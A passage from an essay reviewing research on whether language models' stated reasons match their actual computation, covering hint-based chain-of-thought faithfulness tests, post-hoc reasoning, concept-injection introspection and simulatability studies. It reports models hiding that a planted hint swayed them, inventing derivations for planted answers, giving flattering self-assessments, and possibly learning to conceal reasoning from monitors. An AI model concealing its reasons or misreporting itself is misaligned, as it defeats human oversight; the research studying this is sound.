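The result is the share of hint-influenced answers whose reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that this share was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, according to Young's summary. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't simply due to brevity. Models that learned to exploit the hints through reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

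Young tested twelve models with downloadable weights on 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for acknowledgement. The results also depended a good deal on the judge. A second classifier, which looked for keywords first, put the overall rate for the same cases at 82.6%. It put Qwen3.5-27B at 98.9%, compared with 68.3% from the main judge. A single percentage from such an experiment is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the hint was worded and what the judge counted as acknowledgement.

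Differences between hints are easier to interpret because the same models were given all of them. Models most often acknowledged a hint presented as coming from a stolen answer key (79.4% of the time). The rate was 35.5% for a hint saying that the model had picked the same option in an earlier conversation. That conversation never took place, so the precedent was invented. When it influenced their answers, models usually left it out of their stated reasons.

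Young also compared the chains of thought with the final answers shown to users. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. The gap may also arise because final answers to multiple-choice questions are too brief to give many reasons. In either case "confabulation" is the wrong word, because the hint had already appeared in the model's own text.

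Newer models behave similarly when the hint is simple. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer correctly, with a wrong answer planted in a tag beside the question. All eleven chose the planted answer more often than they did without the hint. The researchers then measured how often each model followed the hint without mentioning it, and subtracted how often it picked the same wrong answer without the hint. The difference was 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron3-120B, and 38 for GPT-5.5.

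### How a model says it adds

A hint missing from a model's stated reasons shows that those reasons are incomplete. In a well-known case from Anthropic, the model gave a definite but wrong account of its method. Lindsey and colleagues, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together the paths gave 95.

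When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, and descriptions of it are common in training text. The model learned to describe addition from those descriptions, while training adjusted its weights until its outputs were right, without requiring the way it added to match the way it described adding.

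This is close to what Nisbett and Wilson describe, since the model reported the method that usually produces a correct sum. The model was asked how it got 95, and its account is false as a reply to that question. The account could be defended as a justification of 95, because the school method does show why 95 is correct.

### Answers that exist before the reasoning

In the addition case, the model gave its explanation after its answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, but the model may already have an answer when it starts writing. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* by looking at activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, at the last point before the model starts to reason.

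They used five small models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. For each model and task they took 500 examples, averaged the activations in the cases that ended in "yes", and subtracted the average for the cases that ended in "no":

w = μ(yes) − μ(no).

The result, w, is a direction in activation space. For a new question, they measured how closely the activations lined up with w and used this to predict the model's eventual answer. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

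| Task | AUC before any reasoning, average of five models | Gain in accuracy from reasoning, average of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 points |
| Judging whether social behaviour is acceptable | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 0.910 | 9.4 points |
| Deciding whether a conclusion follows logically | 0.748 | 9.7 points |

On the first two tasks, the answer could be read almost perfectly before the models wrote their reasoning, and the reasoning hardly improved accuracy. On logic, the answer was much less readable beforehand, and Cox and colleagues conclude that the models were working it out as they wrote. The sports questions fit this pattern less well, because reasoning helped nearly as much as on logic even though the answer was usually readable beforehand.

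The researchers also added a multiple of w to the model's activations while it was writing, which often flipped its answer. On a sports question about Lionel Messi, the unaltered model stated a true premise and answered correctly. The altered model wrote that Messi was a basketball player and drew the opposite conclusion. As in the card trick with the photographs, the intervention led to an answer the model would not otherwise have given, and the model produced a reason for it. In other cases the altered model stated true premises and then gave a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

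This evidence has some gaps. The intervention continued until the final answer, so it may have directly changed the answer as well as what the model "believed" beforehand. In a test on a reasoning model, trained by reinforcement learning to deliberate, the researchers could read the answer with some success but could rarely flip it. The written reasoning also affected answers more than a pure afterthought would. When Cox and colleagues replaced it with three dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, but replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model.

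An early answer doesn't make the later reason false, either. Someone may see at once that a sentence about Napoleon's telephone is absurd and then correctly explain that telephones came later. Cox and colleagues think w captures general concepts such as "impossible", which an explanation could reasonably mention.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They cut off the reasoning at many points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways: from the activations, by making the model answer at once, and by having another language model read the text so far. On fairly easy exam questions, which mostly require recall, the first two methods predicted the answer long before the third did. Boppana and colleagues call this reasoning performative. On hard science questions, all three methods started near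 chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference in how fast predictions from the activations and from the text gained accuracy was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 and 0.227.

Even on easy questions, some of the text reflected the model's internal processing. Changes of mind and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the activations also showed a large shift.

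Predicting an answer from a model's activations may show only that the model is about to name it, not that the model has settled on it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that just before a model names a candidate answer, its activations must contain whatever it needs to write that name. They tested activations from just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate on the way to a correct answer. On a synthetic logic task, they could predict the next name with 96.6% accuracy but the final answer with only 22.1%, against 18.6% for guessing. Before the reasoning began, they could not predict the final answer at all, although the model got 98.7% of these questions right.

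Han and colleagues also report a contrary result. With Qwen3-8B on ordinary exam questions, they could read the final answer far more easily than the next option, and well before the model had mentioned any option. They could not tell whether the model, the task or the method caused the difference. Their objection applies less directly to Cox and colleagues, who took their reading before the first word of reasoning, when most models would not yet be about to name an answer. Together, these studies make it very likely that models often have an answer before they write their reasons for it, at least when the question is easy for them.

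### Leaving out a cause and making one up

The main reply to the hint experiments is that they show models leaving something out, which is a lesser fault than making something up. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies deceptive outputs, counts an explanation that does not reflect how the model reached its answer as a fabrication, and a skipped step or unstated assumption as an omission. A student who says she chose Tide because her mother uses it, and doesn't mention the word pair, may have given a true but incomplete reason.

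Zaman and Srivastava (2025) develop this reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They ran hint experiments on three small models and, like earlier researchers, found that at least 80% of the answers influenced by a hint came with reasoning that didn't mention it. They then tested the same reasoning in other ways. In one test, they used further training to erase a single step of the reasoning from the model's weights and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step whose erasure changed the answer.

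They also let the models try again. If a model leaves out the hint only because it didn't happen to fit into one short account, another attempt may include it. On close to 90% of questions, Gemma-3-4b mentioned the professor's opinion in at least one of sixteen attempts. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly helped for hints in metadata or visual marks.

The 90% is less impressive than it sounds. A model that mentions a hint in just 13% of its attempts has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in sixteen attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), but a user normally sees only one attempt.

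Zaman and Srivastava's stronger point is their finding that part of a hint's influence can pass through reasoning that never mentions the hint. The professor's opinion may lead the model to argue for option C, and that argument then helps produce the answer C. In that case the argument is part of the in-run cause, even though it conceals what prompted it. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that models bend their arguments in a similar way when their training conflicts with their instructions.

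So the case for invention needs examples where the stated reasons are wrong, and there are others besides the addition example. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who used no planted cues and found models that answered "yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". As Cox and colleagues describe it, the models leaned towards one answer and then wrote a justification for it. At least one of the two justifications must contain an error, not just an omission.

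Dhoot and colleagues found signs that a particular stage of training can lead a model to invent reasons for following a hint instead of admitting that it did. They gave simple hints to versions of OLMo-3, whose developers publish checkpoints from each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the model followed hints most often but was also the most open about it. It often worked out the correct answer, wrote that the planted one disagreed, and then gave the planted one anyway. After the next stage, which trained it on pairs of better and worse responses, the model followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to construct a new derivation of the planted answer and present it as its own insight. The final stage, reinforcement learning, did not restore the openness. The change resembles inventing a history for an existing custom, though the evidence comes from a single family of models.

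### Reasoning that a model has to write down

A model can invent reasons for an answer only if it can reach the answer without them. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this limits the problem, because when a task needs more computation than the network can do before it starts writing, the model has to do the work in the text, where a reader can see it.

Dhoot and colleagues tested this with complex hints. Instead of stating the planted answer, these hints gave a rule that the model had to work through to reach it. For most of the eleven models, the rate of following the hint without mentioning it fell to about the level expected by chance. GPT-5.5 fell from 38 points above chance to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed the complex hints often, but almost always said so. The rate remained furthest above chance, at 17 points, for Qwen3.5-122B, which was given a different kind of complex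 hint from the others.

Some of the drop may have a simpler explanation, because the experiment cannot distinguish a model that fails to decode a hint from one that becomes less willing to use it after writing out the calculation. Difficulty also varies from model to model. Most of the models needed to write out their work to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 did almost as well without doing so.

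Dhoot and colleagues tried five types of complex hint and found that models usually wrote out the decoding even when they could have done it silently. For every model and type of hint, the model followed the hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time. This counts against the idea that models conceal their reasons whenever they can. It also means that models don't write out the decoding only because they have to. Dhoot and colleagues warn that models could stop writing out what they can do silently if developers trained them against a monitor that reads their reasoning.

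## The view that stated reasons carry real information about causes

An explanation that leaves out a planted hint can still contain true information about why the model answered as it did. On this more favourable view, stated reasons usually contain such information, and we can measure it by checking how much they help people predict what the model does next.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

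Suppose a model reads a description of a patient, answers that he does not have heart disease, and explains that he is too young for it to be likely. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first would answer about a patient who is thirty years older but otherwise identical. If age drove the first answer, the explanation should help the predictor guess correctly. Researchers call this a test of *simulatability*, meaning how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour on altered inputs.

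Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran the test on 18 models, from very small open ones to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They took 7,000 pairs of cases from seven public datasets on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. The cases in each pair differed in at most two features. Five predictor models guessed the tested model's answer to the second case, either from its answer to the first case alone or from that answer and its explanation.

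The raw improvement in accuracy is hard to compare across models, because a predictor that is already right 95% of the time has little room to improve. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the improvement by the room available:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If a predictor gets 80 of 100 altered cases right without explanations and 86 with them, the normalised gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made the predictions less accurate.

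All 18 models had a positive gain, ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%. For the best models, explanations removed about a third of the predictors' mistakes, after subtracting the right guesses they turned wrong. No predictor could have removed all the mistakes, because models answer partly at random. Always predicting Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have given a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% with its explanations.

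Larger models did not always explain themselves better. The gain rose steadily with size among the six Qwen 3 models and tended to rise among the Gemma 3 models, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size matters little once a model passes a modest level of capability.

The benefit of explanations varied widely by subject, from a gain of 42.8% on diabetes to 6.0% on moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it kept going and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to let the car keep going and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it followed the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and kill the men, so a reader who relied on its stated principle would have predicted the wrong choice.

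Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in 6% to 9% for the frontier models they list. Hidden bias does not seem to be the usual problem, although the dilemma looks like an example of it. When the task was to predict people's incomes, explanations were no more likely to mislead when the two cases differed in sex, race or age. They were more likely to mislead when the cases differed in education or occupation, which are relevant to income but whose influence may be hard to put into words.

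### Asking for an edit that changes the answer

A model can also explain an answer by saying what would have changed it. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then asked each model to edit the text as little as possible so that its own answer would flip. They gave the model the edited text to classify and counted the edit as faithful if the answer flipped.

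They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with one billion to just over 70 billion weights. With each doubling in size, the share of edits that flipped the answer rose by 12 percentage points. Larger models also concentrated their edits on the passages human annotators had marked as evidence. This steady improvement is compatible with the levelling off Mayne and colleagues saw, since many of these models are small.

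In one version of the experiment, the model had to name the main reasons for its answer and then edit the text based on them. Its edits were smaller and overlapped more with the evidence people had marked, but they flipped the answer less often. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, asking for reasons first therefore made the explanations more plausible (convincing to human readers) but less faithful (accurate about the model).

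A successful edit does not require much self-knowledge. Replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" throughout a film review would flip almost any competent model's answer, so suggesting this edit may require only knowledge of what makes a review positive.

### Explanations that another model could have written

The same doubt applies to the example of the heart patient. The explanation "he is too young" may report what caused the model's answer, or it may repeat what any well-read observer knows about heart disease. Either would help the predictor. To tell them apart, we need to check whether an outsider's explanation helps as much.

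Mayne and colleagues did this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Predictors did slightly better with the model's own explanation in all five families. The advantage was smallest for Gemma 3, at 35.0% against 33.2%, and largest for GPT-5, at 35.9% against 31.7%. The researchers take this as evidence of *privileged access*, a model's ability to use information about itself that outsiders lack. Some of the advantage might come from private reasoning text, but not for the Gemma models, which do not write any.

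In their results, most of the benefit does not depend on such access, since the borrowed explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the gain, depending on the family. An outsider that had studied the first model's past answers might have closed some of the remaining gap. So explanations do help people predict a model, on these tasks mainly because different models that reach the same answer tend to give similar and broadly correct reasons.

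In other tests that seemed to show self-knowledge, outsiders have matched the model's own performance. Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that, after writing a sentence, a model could identify its own *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes later work in which the model's guesses followed the style of the text rather than the actual setting, and a different model shown the same text guessed just as well.

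In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined tasks in which a model learns to predict labels that researchers have computed from its own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words, before the network had processed them, did as well as the model or better, so predicting the labels did not require access to the activations.

Models do particularly badly when they describe their general tendencies instead of explaining one answer. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how twelve models behaved on nine tests of traits such as bias, lying under pressure and *sycophancy* (giving in to the user). On the sycophancy test, they recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, separately for each exam subject. They then asked the models to predict these rates. The table gives the average correlation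 between predicted and measured rates (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

| Whose behaviour the question was about | Predictor saw only a description of the situation | Predictor saw the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| That of capable AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models' own, averaged over their answers | 0.10 | 0.35 |

A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than its answers about AI agents in general or other models' answers about themselves. Showing a model its own record on part of a test raised the correlation between its answers and its behaviour to 0.19, but an outside model that read the same record reached 0.28. The experiment did not detect that frontier models were any better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour.

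The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was to make the answers more flattering. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only the description put their own rate about 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general.

These results are less favourable than those of Mayne and colleagues, probably because the questions were different. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that when a model answers a single question, the network has to compute what leads to that answer, so a report could in principle draw on that computation. A tendency to give in on 30% of history questions exists only across many runs, and a single run need not contain the figure. If they are right, we should trust a model more when it explains one answer than when it describes its character. What caused the tendency in training is even further from anything computed in a single run.

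### Concept injection

An outsider can match a model's account of itself only if the text that both can read contains the relevant information. Researchers can rule this out by changing something inside the network without changing the text, then asking the model about the change. Anthropic did this in experiments it first reported in 2025, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes them.

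Lindsey found a pattern of activations that stands for bread by recording the model's activations for the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activations for similar requests about other words. In a new prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network and asked whether it detected one. While the model processed this prompt, Lindsey added the bread pattern to its activations at one layer, or stage of processing.

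To succeed, the model had to coherently report an injected thought and name the right concept. It also had to report the thought before mentioning the word for that concept, because otherwise it could have noticed that it was writing about, for example, bread for no reason and inferred the injection from its own text, as any reader could.

At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models falsely reported one. To test whether injecting a concept simply makes a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often.

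Lindsey sets four conditions for calling a report introspective. It must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and this dependence must run inside the network rather than through text the model has already written. The model must also have some representation of the state as its own, not just an impulse to say the word. The experiments support the first three conditions, but the evidence for the fourth is only indirect, since it rests on the point that answering yes or no about an unexpected thought takes a step beyond saying "bread".

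Opus 4.1 failed in most trials. In one, after an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". When it succeeded, it often described the thought as overly intense or as a sudden awareness. Lindsey could not check these details and suspects that the model made some of them up.

In another experiment, Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's own reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. This resembles the card trick with the photographs. Opus 4.1 typically said the word was an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations from before the reply, it tended to say it had meant the word. So its answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, and not only on whether the word suited the conversation. The injection could also make the model claim an intention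 it never had.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Several groups have since repeated concept injection on models with public weights. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two of the largest, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent trials but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. "Apple" made up 74.8% of its wrong guesses.

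Qwen seems to have detected that something was unusual and then filled in a common, concrete noun, whereas we would expect partial access to the content to produce wrong guesses related to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who get a real signal that something has happened and make up a story about what it was. In the controls, at one of the best settings, Qwen under injection said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, but some of its yes answers evidently came from a greater willingness to agree.

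In small models, a greater willingness to say yes may fully explain reports of injected thoughts. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared how injections affected answers to the question about injected thoughts and to factual questions whose answer is no. Across 40 combinations of layer and injection strength, the push towards yes was almost identical for both, with a correlation of 0.999.

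*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma3-27B detects injected patterns, an ability that a simple bias towards answering "yes" could not fully explain. Some features in the network respond to many different kinds of injected patterns and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Naming the injected concept depends on largely separate parts of the network, which fits the finding that models can detect an injection and still get its content wrong.

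The model's denials are partly a product of training. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from zero to 7.3%. They suspect that training models to refuse also teaches them to deny having thoughts. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights normally denied any injection, although its activations showed signs of detecting one. Adding a document to the prompt arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the model's sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9% and barely increased false reports. A model's self-reports can therefore omit information that is available in the network.

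In OLMo-3.1-32B, reliable detection first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse responses. After the same stage, the related model that Dhoot and colleagues tested tended to invent derivations for planted answers. The same kind of training can apparently make a model better at reporting one sort of internal event and worse at disclosing what influenced its answer.

Singh and colleagues question what the models are detecting. In the usual experiment, only the trials with an injection are strange, so a model could succeed by noticing that something is odd. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. Neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart, even with a separate option for manipulation through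 the prompt.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that noticing an internal disturbance is itself a form of introspection, provided the report depends on the disturbance and is not just a direct effect of it on the model's choice of words. This is a reasonable use of the word, but the condition is hard to meet. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) proposes a way to separate such direct effects from real access to the altered state, and the two models in its early results could not detect the change at all.

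A model's report that something is odd does little to explain its answer unless the model can also identify what is odd. Concept injection shows that a model's report can depend on an internal state that no reader of the conversation could see. It does not show that the reasons models ordinarily give for their answers depend on internal states in this way, and the many wrong guesses suggest that any access models have to those states is narrow.

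### Training models to explain themselves

Ordinary training rarely checks a model's explanations against what the network did, but several groups have now trained models to explain themselves accurately. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, the researchers put hints into multiple-choice questions and recorded how Qwen3-8B's answers changed when they removed the hints. They then trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict these changes in Qwen's answers. Before training, Qwen predicted the result exactly in 8.9% of cases. After training, it did so in 83.4%, compared with 58.1% for Llama.

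This is a stricter control than swapping explanations, because the outsider has studied the same evidence. The advantage may still not belong only to the model itself. When the task was to describe what various internal features of Llama-3.1-8B respond to, the closely related Llama-3-8B did as well as the model itself, and both did better than Qwen3-8B, so the advantage seems to come from having similar internals.

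A correct prediction also does not show that a model has inspected its earlier computation, because, as Singh and colleagues point out, the model may predict its own behaviour by simulating it. In the hint experiment, for example, the question is still in the prompt, so Qwen could work out what it would answer without the hint. A model with different weights would predict Qwen's answer less accurately. An explanation produced this way would still be useful.

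In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that explanations can become tied to the computation they describe. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its own earlier behaviour, with a penalty for changing that behaviour. The behaviour still changed a little, so some of the training explanations became outdated. In test cases where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model described its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints in exam questions, 82% for moral judgements about Reddit stories, and 63% for refusals. This differs from an invented tradition, in which people keep repeating an account they learned from others, because the model mostly stopped giving the explanations it had learned once they no longer matched its behaviour.

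Guo and colleagues also copied activations from one question into another at many points in the network. Changes that altered the model's answer altered its explanation in the same direction (correlation 0.89), which suggests that the model used much of the same computation for both. Without the penalty for changing its behaviour, the correlation was only 0.53, and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. Training therefore has to create this link, and here it did so for three narrow tasks in which the researchers knew the possible cause in advance.

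*Would this change your answer?* covers a much wider range of causes. In it, an AI investigator searched for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The model got the range of the function's output wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the two parameters a and b, the model got the range wrong in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the error.

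The researchers then trained models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved a lot, even on kinds of prompt they had not trained on, and roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the same conversation. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were each trained on data about the other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did. Almost the same pair of models had shown a large advantage for self-explanation in the hint experiment.

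The difference may be due to the tasks. A model can work through a multiple-choice question internally, but it is much harder to estimate how often thirty long responses would contain a particular mistake. For behaviour like this, most of the usable evidence may be in the conversation itself. The same researchers gave Opus 4.8 three tools for reading the target model's activations, and none of them improved its predictions.

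They also tried training models to write explanations in their own words, the form users normally see. The trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because many of their confident, specific claims about which edits would change the behaviour were wrong.

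## The view that reasons justify and commit rather than report causes

The tests described so far check whether a stated reason accurately reports what happened in the network. On a third view, what matters is whether the reason supports the act and whether the speaker goes on to act accordingly. On this view, the call-centre worker who says she keeps calls short to save customers' time has committed herself to not hurrying a customer who would rather talk for longer.

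A reason can fail this standard even when nobody knows what caused the act. In the dilemma about the swerving car, GPT-5.2 did not keep to the principle it had given, whatever computation produced its first choice. So when Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour, they were also measuring how consistently models act on the reasons they give.

### Myth as a charter

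The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, who lived in the Trobriand Islands off New Guinea during the First World War, gave an early version of this view in *Myth in Primitive Psychology* (1926). He argued that the islanders' origin myths served as a charter for present institutions, much as a written charter grants a town its rights, and that the islanders did not tell them out of curiosity about the past. In one story, the ancestors of the clans came out of a hole in the ground as animals. The dog ate an unclean fruit, so the pig called it a commoner and declared itself chief. The story justified the position of the highest-ranking family on the islands, which belonged to the pig's clan.

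Malinowski also noticed that when a powerful group moved into land that belonged to others, a myth would appear that made the new arrangement look proper. Such a myth resembles what Hobsbawm later called an invented tradition, but Malinowski cared more about what it did for people than about whether it was true.

But a charter usually works only if people believe it. The flute-playing monks' decree would have been useless to them if everyone had known it was a forgery. So the people who rely on an institution's story have to care whether it is true, even though we can describe what the story does for the institution without asking.

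### Justifying an answer by its content

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, makes a similar argument about language models. Someone who asks a model "why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that, if true, would make sense of the answer, rather than a list of activations. The model writes these reasons the same way it wrote the answer, by predicting text, except that the answer is now part of its input. Choi thinks people are in much the same position, since they explain their remarks without reporting what their neurons did.

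This leaves out a common kind of cause, one that anyone could state in ordinary words. Memorising "ocean–moon" influenced the student who said "Tide", and a professor's preference for option C led a model to pick it. People who ask for a reason often want to know about causes like these, and a model could mention them without describing its activations.

In some settings, though, people are owed a justification in Choi's sense. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) considers lenders that use AI to assess applicants under the European Union's Consumer Credit Directive. It argues that an applicant should receive the facts of the case, the applicable legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them that a supervisory body can also examine. Technical details of how the model transformed the data would not meet this need.

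The argument works well where facts and rules determine the right answer. If a lender's rules exclude anyone below a certain income, an applicant who earns less has no claim to the loan, however the model reached its answer. But where the lender has discretion, a respectable argument about income could hide that the model refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode.

*From Plausible to Actionable* proposes that people treat a model's explanations as arguments to weigh. A medical model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. But the paper also warns that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and it treats usefulness as an addition to faithfulness rather than a substitute for it.

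These two positions are compatible if they apply to different uses. The doctor can check the evidence without knowing why the model listed it, but an engineer trying to fix a wrong diagnosis needs to know what caused it. The doctor should still be careful, because the paper notes that people often find models' explanations persuasive when the answers are wrong.

### Believing a reason after making it up

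Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that people rationalise when they act first and then concoct beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational. They often go on to adopt these beliefs and desires. In one experiment he cites, researchers tricked people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between holidays in Greece and Thailand. Those who thought they had chosen Greece came to like it more. In other experiments, people were more likely to choose an object again after choosing it once, so the change affects what they do as well as what they say about themselves.

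Cushman observes that instincts, habits and social norms guide much of what people do without any reasoning. Evolution, reward and culture have shaped these influences, so they contain useful information. In Fiji, for example, a taboo forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood, most of which is toxic. Most women follow the taboo because it is the norm. A woman who concludes from her own behaviour that the seafood must be dangerous is wrong about why she avoids it, but she has learned something true about seafood. She can then work out that she shouldn't feed it to a baby or a sick relative, which the taboo doesn't mention. Cushman calls this kind of reason a "useful fiction".

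To be useful, the process must favour plausible beliefs. Cushman compares it to Bayesian inference, which can be written as

P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief).

A woman who knows nothing about snakes might recoil from one by instinct. The belief that snakes shoot crossbows would explain her reaction just as well as the belief that they bite. But given what she knows about animals, the crossbow belief is far less likely to be true to begin with, so she should conclude that snakes bite.

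The theory assumes that the behaviour was sensible, which is doubtful for some habits that language models pick up in training. If one of OpenAI's goblin-prone models inferred from its own replies that readers like goblins, it would be wrong, because a misdirected reward produced the habit. Cushman claims only that rationalisation is useful on average, and it may be less useful for models than for people.

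Models also don't adopt their reasons as people do. An explanation can influence what a model writes later in the same conversation, but it leaves the weights unchanged unless someone trains the model on it.

### What Cushman's critics added

In *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, a commentary on Cushman's article, Stafford questioned how well established the phenomenon is. Other commentators pointed out that people often rationalise before they act, and Cushman agreed in his reply. His example is someone who has good reasons to skip dessert but habitually eats cake, and who decides that refusing it would disappoint Lisa on her birthday. The person makes this excuse before eating the cake, and it may help cause them to eat it.

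This creates a difficulty for the theory. When habit and reasoning conflict, one has to give way, and a person whose reasoning always gives way will collect excuses for bad habits. Cushman suggests that the more trustworthy one should prevail, but he leaves open how the mind decides which that is.

Several commentators thought that rationalisation mainly helps people live with others. Someone who gives coherent reasons and keeps to them is easier to predict, and so easier to cooperate with. On this account, a stated reason is valuable because it commits the speaker to acting consistently with it, even if it misdescribes why they acted as they did. Cushman welcomed this as an extension of his theory.

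Other commentators described groups that hold together by distorting the truth, as when a politician's supporters think up innocent explanations for an apparently corrupt act. Cushman concedes that such cases have little to do with extracting useful information. The monks' forged decree is a similar case, since it served to protect privileges.

### How an invented reason becomes a cause

People can continue a practice for a reason that had nothing to do with how it began. Deeg finds that the legend of Puhua increasingly influenced the lists of flute pieces from about 1780. Between 1823 and 1838, the flute player Hisamatsu Fūyō wrote three works that connected playing with Zen, including the idea of reaching enlightenment through a single sound. "I become the bamboo and the bamboo becomes me", he wrote of the accomplished player. Most of his advice was about how to play the instrument, but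 by the early twentieth century players such as Tani Kyōchiku were travelling with the flute as a spiritual exercise. Zen was by then part of why they played, though it didn't explain why beggars had played in the sixteenth century.

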